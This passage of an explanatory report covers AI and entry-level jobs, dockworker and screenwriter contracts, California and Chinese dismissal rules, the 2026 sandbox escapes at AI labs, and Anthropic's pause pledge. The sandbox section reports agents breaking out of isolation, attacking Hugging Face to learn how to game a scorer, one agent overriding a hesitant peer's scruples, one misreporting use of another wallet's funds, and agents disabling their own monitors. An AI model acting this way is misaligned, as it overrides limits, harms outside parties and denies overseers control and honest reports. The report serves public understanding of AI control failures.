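The last figure depends heavily on the trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so the other 800,000 missing jobs are projected growth that did not happen. The report also found that entry-level jobs made up a slightly smaller share of advertisements in industries that use AI widely, 3% to 8% below the average since 2021. Advertisements are weaker evidence than payrolls, and they can change quickly. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July and 29% in September.

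Employer surveys are also mixed. According to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), the OECD found that 11% of employers adopting AI had reduced their workforce over the past year, while more than three times as many had added staff. Only some of those that had made reductions gave AI as a major reason. The hiring does not show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt it. Among employers that had made cuts related to AI, nearly half said younger workers had suffered more, while 9% said older or more experienced workers had.

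### How hiring can weaken while unemployment stays low

In October 2026 American unemployment was 4.1% and employers added 165,000 jobs, according to official figures in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). This is compatible with a bad market for beginners, because unemployment depends on how many people lose or leave jobs as well as how many find them. If a share *s* of workers becomes unemployed each month and a share *f* of the unemployed finds work, the unemployment rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). It stays the same if both shares fall by a quarter, as in this invented example:

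| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who become unemployed each month | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Unemployed people who find a job each month | 28% | 21% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| New job seekers still looking after six months | 14% | 24% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that hiring and departures have both fallen across the labour market since 2022, in every age group. People who already have jobs are safer than before, while people looking for their first job are affected only by the slower hiring.

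Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates, although on this account there should have been one. This is probably partly because graduates who can't get the jobs they trained for take other work. A would-be programmer with a part-time job in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the payroll study, which covers only full-time employees. Jobs in less exposed occupations also made up for much of the loss, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2% in the payroll data.

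The household survey is also fairly small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider it too imprecise to track young workers in particular occupations. It could therefore miss a moderate rise in graduate unemployment, but not a very large one, so Fairlie and Wu's result rules out the more alarming predictions for the class of 2026.

### Interest rates, remote work and pandemic hiring

Other changes at about the same time could also have reduced hiring. Interest rates rose, remote work became common, and technology companies wanted fewer workers after hiring too many during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other respects. The table shows how much employment at ages 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. One sample follows firms present since 2018, and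 the other follows those present since 2021.

| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. High rates may still have reduced white-collar hiring in general, so they remain a plausible cause of some of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

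Remote work accounts for slightly more of the gap. Adjusting for it reduces the gap by 15% in one sample and 4% in the other. Fairlie and Wu also found some link in 2026 between unemployment among young graduates and occupations that allow remote work. Employers might reasonably prefer experienced people for remote jobs, because beginners would have nobody beside them to answer questions.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. It removes at least half of the gap, and neither estimate in the last row can be distinguished from zero. One possible reason is that the job market has worsened for all young graduates. All4Ed (2026) summarises research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland showing that college graduates' chances of finding a job had been declining for decades, since well before AI. But AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, so adjusting for education may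 also remove some of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports the second explanation.

Pandemic hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards would be expected. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the claim that AI caused the early-career decline. Their study is one of several that found exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had returned to about their earlier position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms, which did much of the over-hiring.

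The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation. The gap began to open in 2023, when models were far too unreliable to do a junior employee's job. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, says that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms are cutting. Some employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but that can hardly explain all of the early decline.

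In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet be certain whether AI caused the changes. Their evidence about automation and age makes it likely that AI caused some of the changes, but the effect of education makes it unlikely that AI caused all of the 19%.

### Amodei's forecast so far

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the payroll study, cites the forecast. The five years end in May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong, and the word "could" would make it hard to refute even then.

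His pace, however, can be checked against employment data. Halving a group of jobs in five years at a steady rate means losing about 12% of them every eleven months. Between July 2025 and June 2026, young people's employment in exposed occupations went from 15% to 19% below the level it would have reached by keeping pace, a further relative fall of about 5%. Even if AI caused all of that fall, the same rate would produce a relative fall of only about 23% over the five years to May 2030.

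Amodei was right about the direction and about beginners being affected, but the decline is less than half as fast as his prediction requires. He could still be right if it accelerates. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has admitted he expected more displacement by now. Chief executives of AI companies benefit when people think their products can replace workers, although Amodei's warning also invites regulation that his company might not want.

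Like Hinton's forecast about radiologists, this one would have been harmful career advice. A student who abandoned software in 2025 because she expected half the junior jobs to vanish soon would have left an occupation that was still growing. But getting a first job in the field has become harder, so telling her that AI would make no difference would also have misled her.

### Acemoglu's two estimates

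The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, used to be among the most prominent sceptics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving per task, and he expected both to be modest.

NDTV Profit reports that in October 2026 he told CBS News that American unemployment could triple over the next decade if businesses and policymakers do nothing. That would raise it from 4.1% to about 12%. He presented this as a worst case, so it does not replace the earlier estimate, which was closer to a central one.

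AI can also displace workers without raising productivity much. An insurer that replaces a $60,000 clerk with a $57,000 AI system saves only 5%, but the clerk still loses her job. An economy with many such replacements could have both disappointing growth and high unemployment.

Acemoglu seems to have changed his mind about speed. He now describes the transformation as happening across many sectors at once in one or two years, whereas the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate that AI will affect only a small part of the economy in a decade, and the employment data up to October show no change that fast. He still thinks the outcome depends on choices, and would use taxes and other policies to encourage firms to keep workers and design AI that helps them.

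Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, takes a more moderate view. He says AI has displaced relatively few workers so far, but warns that workers would find it hard to adjust to rapid change (Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*). Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over ten years, up from its previous estimate of 6% to 7%, but expects many of them to find other jobs.

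Goldman also warns that a recession could speed this up, because firms short of revenue look for ways to cut labour costs. Low unemployment in 2026 depends on employers keeping the people they have. If a downturn made them lay off staff in exposed occupations, they could use AI instead of hiring replacements when demand recovered. Experienced workers, whom weak hiring has barely affected so far, would then be looking for jobs alongside the graduates.

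## Union contracts and employment law

Most software developers have little legal protection against AI, and weak hiring has mainly hurt people who don't yet have a job to protect. Some other workers have rules written specifically for them. The number of jobs such a rule saves depends on whether it restricts how an employer makes decisions, restricts which machines the employer may use, or sets a minimum number of workers.

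Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks buys software that can do the work of 60. If the law requires a manager to approve every dismissal, the manager can approve 60 dismissals. If the law bans the software, all 100 clerks keep their jobs for as long as the ban lasts and the insurer keeps its customers. If a union contract requires one clerk for every 500 claims, the number of jobs depends on the number of claims, however good the software is.

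| Rule | Who it covers | What it mainly restricts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dockworkers' contract | Dockworkers handling containers and vehicles from Maine to Texas | Machines and staffing | 30 September 2030 |
| Hollywood screenwriters' agreement | Writers working under the union's contract | Pay and credit for AI scripts, and staffing | 1 May 2030 |
| California's SB 947 | Employees, but not contractors | How employers decide to fire or discipline | No end date (starts 1 July 2027) |
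| Chinese court rulings | Employees with labour contracts | Grounds for dismissal | No end date |

### One operator for each crane

The dockworkers have the strongest protection of the four groups. *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025) reports that their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024 and that nearly 99% of members approved the contract that followed. The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) signed it for the employers.

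USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers may operate new cranes remotely to stack containers in the yard, but each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

If a terminal had 20 such cranes and software that let one person supervise five of them, it could manage with four operators. The contract would still require 20 at busy times.

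The union cannot block other new technology indefinitely. An employer has to announce its plans and negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, and an arbitrator can then impose a binding decision. The procedure takes about seven months plus the arbitration hearings, unless both sides agree to extend it.

An employer that breaks the technology rules has to pay $10,000 a day, which may not be enough to deter a large terminal. At the top basic wage of $54 an hour, employing 16 fewer operators would save the imaginary terminal about $6,900 per eight-hour shift, or $13,800 a day with two shifts. The union's stronger deterrent is its right to withhold labour if an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation.

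S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous East Coast contract, which expired in September 2024, also prohibited fully automated terminals. On the Pacific coast, by contrast, the employers' association PMA points out in its *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) that the dockworkers' contract forbids the union from interfering with employers' right to introduce labour-saving devices. Employers on both coasts can buy the same machines, so the East Coast ban is a human-set limit that has held without a technical barrier.

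However, the contract gives employers more reason to automate once it expires. It raises the top basic wage from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029, so each operator they could replace will cost them 62% more than when the contract began.

### Scripts and writers' rooms

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract with rules on AI, summarized by their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA (2023)). Under the contract, AI cannot write or rewrite "literary material", the term for the writing that earns pay and credit. Companies cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given came from it.

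Companies can still generate a script with AI and hand it to a writer, but they can't pay the writer only for a rewrite, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Writers Guild of America East. This rule doesn't ban the software, but it removes much of the financial reason to start with an AI draft.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the 2023 agreement also requires most series to hire at least three senior writers, known as writer-producers, and more writers if there are more episodes. This minimum does not apply if one writer or team writes every episode.

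The replacement agreement took effect on 2 May 2026 and preserves all the AI protections, according to the summary in WGA (2026). Companies must now also notify the union if they license writers' work to train commercial generative AI. The union can ask to discuss payment for the writers, but the summary includes no right to payment. From January 2027, more subscription programmes must employ two writers besides the showrunner during production.

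The same summary says that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of writing jobs. It does not attribute the contraction to AI, and the AI rules could not have prevented it. If a company makes six series instead of ten, a minimum of three writer-producers per series guarantees 18 jobs instead of 30. The dockworkers' rule on cranes has the same limitation, because an employer needs no operator for a crane it does not run. Both contracts set staffing only for work that employers choose to do.

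### Firing decisions in California and Europe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person check the result against supporting evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, and must tell the employee that it used the system.

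This should prevent some unfair dismissals. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reports that an employee is often absent, but a human reviewer discovers that she is on legally protected leave. The employer can't then use the software's finding to fire her.

The law does much less for someone whose work AI has taken over. If a manager decides that AI can answer most customer emails and that the company no longer needs 40 of its 100 support staff, SB 947 does not prevent him from dismissing them. If he uses software to rank the staff and dismisses the 40 ranked lowest, a person has to check the rankings, but the company can still cut 40 jobs. The law also does not require it to hire anyone later.

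Even the human check could be superficial, because the law sets no minimum time for it. The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that this will cause litigation. But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a dismissal, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or did not primarily rely on the system. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but they can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court.

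Lawmakers narrowed the protection considerably to get it passed. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, calling its restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). An earlier version of SB 947 would have let workers sue for damages themselves (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026), but legislators removed that right.

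A companion law, SB 951, addresses layoffs more directly by adding to the 60 days' notice that California already requires before a mass layoff. From January 2027, the notice must state whether automation is a substantial cause, which jobs it affects and what technology is replacing them (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026)). A mass layoff means at least 50 people within 30 days, so laying off the 40 support staff would not qualify. The notices may improve the data on layoffs, though employers in New York have almost never admitted that automation was a cause when the state asked.

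The European Union's AI Act goes further. It classes systems used for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, and requires employers to have people oversee them and to inform the workers affected. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). California's legislature could also weaken or delay SB 947 before it takes effect in July 2027.

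### China's courts make dismissal more expensive

Chinese courts have rejected replacement by AI as a reason for dismissal. The Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to continue and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Companies have argued that AI is such a change.

A technology company in Hangzhou paid a worker named Zhou 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month to check the output of language models. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the court found the dismissal unlawful. The kind of major change that can justify dismissal is normally something like a merger or relocation, and a job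 with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached the same conclusion in the case of a map data collector. It reasoned that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive and could not pass the risk on to its employee. In June 2026 a court in Guangzhou published a similar ruling in favor of Wei, a graphic designer. He received 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 his employer had already paid, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

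These workers won money, but there is no sign that any of them got their old job back. In the Beijing case, the employee demanded the compensation for unlawful dismissal, which is double the statutory severance (Taylor Wessing (2026)). The rulings therefore raise the cost of replacing people more than they prevent it. The offer Zhou rejected was worth about twelve and a half months of his salary. Even if the company had to pay twice that, it would save the same amount in salary in about 25 months, ignoring the cost of the AI.

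A company in financial trouble may have more freedom to dismiss workers. The Hangzhou court noted that Zhou's employer had not shown downsizing or operational difficulties (Fortune, 2026). Workers also have to bring a case, and Zhou's went through arbitration and two courts. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

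The rulings also don't help people who have never been hired. In June 2026 nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job.

### Few exposed workers have a union

Most Americans whose work AI can do have no union to negotiate a contract like the dockworkers'. Unions represented 11.2% of employees in 2025, including non-members whose jobs fall under a union contract, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). But only 5.9% of private-sector employees were members, and membership was lower still in several industries with a lot of office work: 1.3% in professional and technical services, 1.2% in insurance and 0.8% in finance.

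Figures by occupation are slightly higher. Unions represented 4.7% of computer and mathematical workers in 2023 and 5.1% of workers in business and financial operations in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Education, training and library occupations are much more unionised, with 32.5% of workers belonging to a union. Among workers aged 16 to 24, who have suffered most from weak hiring in exposed occupations, 4.7% were members.

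The dockworkers' contract covers very few people. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports 24,000 employees in container handling, while S&P Global reported 45,000 dockworkers before the negotiations. The higher figure is about 0.03% of American employees.

Office workers could join unions, but they would probably find it harder to win the same terms as dockworkers. A dock strike stops ships that have few other places to unload. If an insurer's clerks went on strike, the insurer could send the claims to another office or country, or process them with the software the clerks were striking against.

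### Productivity and time to adjust

Economists commonly object that rules like these slow productivity growth and can move work elsewhere. The imaginary terminal has to pay 20 crane operators when four would do, and its customers bear some of the cost. Some customers might ship through Pacific ports instead, although this makes little sense for goods going to Atlanta. Software and office work can move much more easily than port work.

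Protection from dismissal can also discourage hiring. If a company expects to pay a year's salary to dismiss an employee, it may not hire a beginner whose work AI might soon do. High youth unemployment in China is consistent with this, but the country's sluggish economy could also explain it. Young Americans also have trouble finding jobs in work exposed to AI, even though their employers can dismiss people cheaply.

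The usual reply is that a delay gives workers time to adjust. The dockworkers' contract lasts six years, long enough for older workers to retire and younger ones to retrain. Pan Helin, an economist who advises China's industry ministry, accepts that displacement by AI may be inevitable, but argues that companies owe the affected workers reasonable reassignment and adequate compensation. The judge in Wei's case said employers should offer another position or training before ending a contract.

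Dockworkers also have an older arrangement that avoids some of the lost productivity. Shipping containers eliminated much of the work of loading cargo piece by piece. Since 1960, employers have paid a royalty on containerised cargo that union members do not pack or unpack. The first three royalties, which took effect between 1960 and 1977, are normally $1 per ton each, so together they raise up to $60 for a container with 20 tons of cargo. Two pay for extra wages and the other pays for healthcare. Employers could use the containers and the remaining dockworkers got a share of the savings, but the royalties did not create jobs for people the ports no longer needed.

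Both union contracts expire in 2030, within the near term. Employers can use the years until then to choose machines and plan new terminals, just as the insurers in the invented example used a technical delay to replace their software. If the next contract drops the ban on full automation, the dockworkers who expected it to last will have the least time to prepare.

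## Isolated test environments: the failures of 2026

A sandbox restricts the AI itself, whereas contracts and employment laws restrict what employers do with it. Sandboxes have often seemed the most dependable limit, because a system that can't reach the outside world can do little harm there and its owner can always turn it off.

### The off switch and its early critics

In a BBC talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned the idea in passing and did not claim it would always work. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, relied on it more heavily in June 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine getting out of hand and start turning off the computers.

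The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that developers could first run advanced AI in a simulated world, with no way to reach the real one. But he admitted that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because people must observe an AI for it to be useful to them, and an AI they can observe can affect them.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that because machines work much faster than people, human criticism of them "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was impractical because a fast-thinking captive could give its keepers helpful advice that would also set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI in typed conversations with people who were sure they would not release him, and persuaded the first two to let him out.

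The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 didn't have to persuade anyone to let them out. Vinge and Yudkowsky had expected a captive AI to escape by persuading its guards.

An isolated test environment is reassuring only if the AI system stays inside it, or if people notice that it has left and stop it in time. Two incidents at OpenAI tested these conditions.

### July: the attack on Hugging Face

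In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it disclosed the incident on 21 July. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its public models because it wanted to measure the most the tested models could do.

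The isolation had already failed in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. The agents were also leaving each other messages on an internal system, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work separately. A team at the company saw signs of both in late May. The next warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed the internal system, but the managers who dealt with it did not realise how significant the earlier signs were. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about and had rebuilt the system by 8 July, but the agents regained internet access the same day.

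Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

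The agents were trying to pass the test, and within four hours they had found a general way to get the hidden answers without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained this way. Agents most often joined the attack on another company to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so breaking into the company did not raise the agents' scores.

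Some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Another agent paused because it recognised that it had no permission to attack an outside company, but continued when a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own systems three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Schmidt was right that people would notice, but Hugging Face's staff noticed the attack before OpenAI's did.

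### September: two and a half hours to stop one agent

In August OpenAI announced stricter isolation and closer monitoring. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on 20 September an agent training on an information-search task found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet anyway.

An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). In August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert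 was in that category, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI had at least become much faster at noticing:

| What OpenAI's agents did | Began | OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent test currency from a stranger's account | 26 June | 25 September | 91 days |
| Went back online and attacked Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | 12 minutes |

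The first case comes from The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). The testnet ETH had no real value, but the agent reported the task as complete without mentioning whose funds it had used.

The September agent did nothing serious with its extra time. It sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. But much can happen in a few hours. In July, once one agent had found a way to take data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. Wiener's objection applies well here because OpenAI knew about the problem almost at once but still acted much more slowly than its agents could have.

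Politicians have responded by proposing compulsory off switches. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the US homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and California's governor signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance a switch for the most capable models. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are built to survive the failure of any one part, and the developer may not control all of them. OpenAI had a simpler problem in September, when its existing automatic stop didn't work.

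### Incidents at other laboratories

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a test earlier in the year, Anthropic told a model to try to escape. The model succeeded and then emailed a researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do (Gold, in *What went wrong*).

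A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta announced that one of its models had gone online and hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, a firm it had hired to run cybersecurity tests (SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026)). The Straits Times also lists Google's DeepMind among the developers whose models have caused breaches in recent months.

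According to OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute found in August that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, while looking for a way into a simulated network. One of the actions used access that another laboratory's agent had left open. The agents were allowed to use the internet, but nobody had told them exactly what they could do there, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause.

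These incidents are hard to count because companies disclose them selectively. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had hardly changed in a decade. OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers had reported it.

### Bad configuration or a weak limit

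Badly arranged tests may explain most of this. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that OpenAI's sandbox was not completely cut off from the network in July, and Meta and Anthropic blamed misconfigurations. The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

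The damage was limited too. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other models, applications or software packages. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

On this reading, the faults can be repaired, and some of the repairs look good. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system and found that it would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

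However, the missing safeguards are a weaker excuse than they seem. Companies test dangerous abilities in a sandbox so that they can remove the other safeguards, so the isolation has to work without them. A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack either. As a rough estimate, it would have cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, and one agent's discovery was enough to let hundreds of others in. The replay may also overstate how well the new monitoring works, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour.

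The September case was a fairer test because OpenAI did not know in advance what the agent would do. The isolation failed, although the monitoring worked. The agent was supposed to be searching for information, so a hacking exercise cannot explain what happened.

The pessimistic reading is that configuration errors are normal and capable agents will find them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the company's training environments. In a system like that, somebody will always leave a gap. A gap that no employee would stumble on is much more dangerous when a thousand agents are searching for gaps and sharing what they find.

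The repairs so far support this reading. The July repairs failed within a day and the August ones within about a month. OpenAI then had its own agents attack the few connections it had kept for purposes such as logging, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). Security normally improves this way, and OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions. But finding so many vulnerabilities after two rounds of repairs is discouraging.

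A sandbox is a human-set limit, but this one had always depended partly on the models' technical shortcomings. Gaps in the isolation did little harm while models were bad at finding and exploiting them. The limit weakened as models improved, though nobody had decided to relax it. OpenAI now says that without sufficient safeguards its models can exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and it expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to catch up soon.

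### What a temporary escape is evidence of

Neither incident was a lasting loss of control. The models ran on OpenAI's own computers, and staff could end the runs once they had identified them. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried hard to fool the scoring program. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would resist permanent shutdown.

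These failures are much better evidence about isolation, because a sandbox is supposed to contain a system whatever its goal. The gaps that let agents out to look for test answers could also have let out an agent with a more harmful goal.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something more severe in different circumstances, and whether the developer's repairs deal with the cause. METR and Redwood's own investigation could not settle the second question because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned repairs. The public therefore mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

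### The California lawsuit

Official investigators have not settled the matter either. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer (Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). His inquiry has apparently published no findings.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its testing was a public nuisance and that it misled the public about safety. He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports rather than confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI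 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). SGGP, relaying NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public. If so, anyone who judged sandboxes by the published incidents saw only about a third of the cases.

Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's view is more reassuring because it implies that a more careful company could have contained its agents, whereas OpenAI's defence suggests that no laboratory can yet rely on its sandboxes.

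### Going offline after all

After pausing training, OpenAI restarted it on 1 October without access to the live internet. Its models now practise on stored copies of web pages. This is close to the old advice to just disconnect the models, which the security engineer had complained of receiving in five to ten comments on nearly every post.

Laboratories had reasons not to do this earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating AI data centres from the internet would more or less require moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told CNN that companies have a strong incentive to go without such controls unless their competitors have them too. Even so, InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun to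 limit its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

Disconnecting the models from the internet has not made the sandbox perfect. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's testing agents also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" and adds layers of monitoring. These can also fail. In early October, agents weakened their own monitoring in two internal coding jobs (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)).

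Offline training also protects people only until the developer releases the model. Customers buy agents to browse websites and answer email, which an agent in a sealed environment can't do, much as Chalmers pointed out. Even during training, OpenAI plans to restore access once its other safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it has not explained what improvements that would take.

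## Company promises, pauses and restricted releases

OpenAI will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to reconnect its models to the internet. Under most limits on AI developers, the company likewise writes the rule, judges whether it has complied and can change the rule later. A rule faces its first real test when following it would delay a valuable product.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

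Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the precautions needed at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

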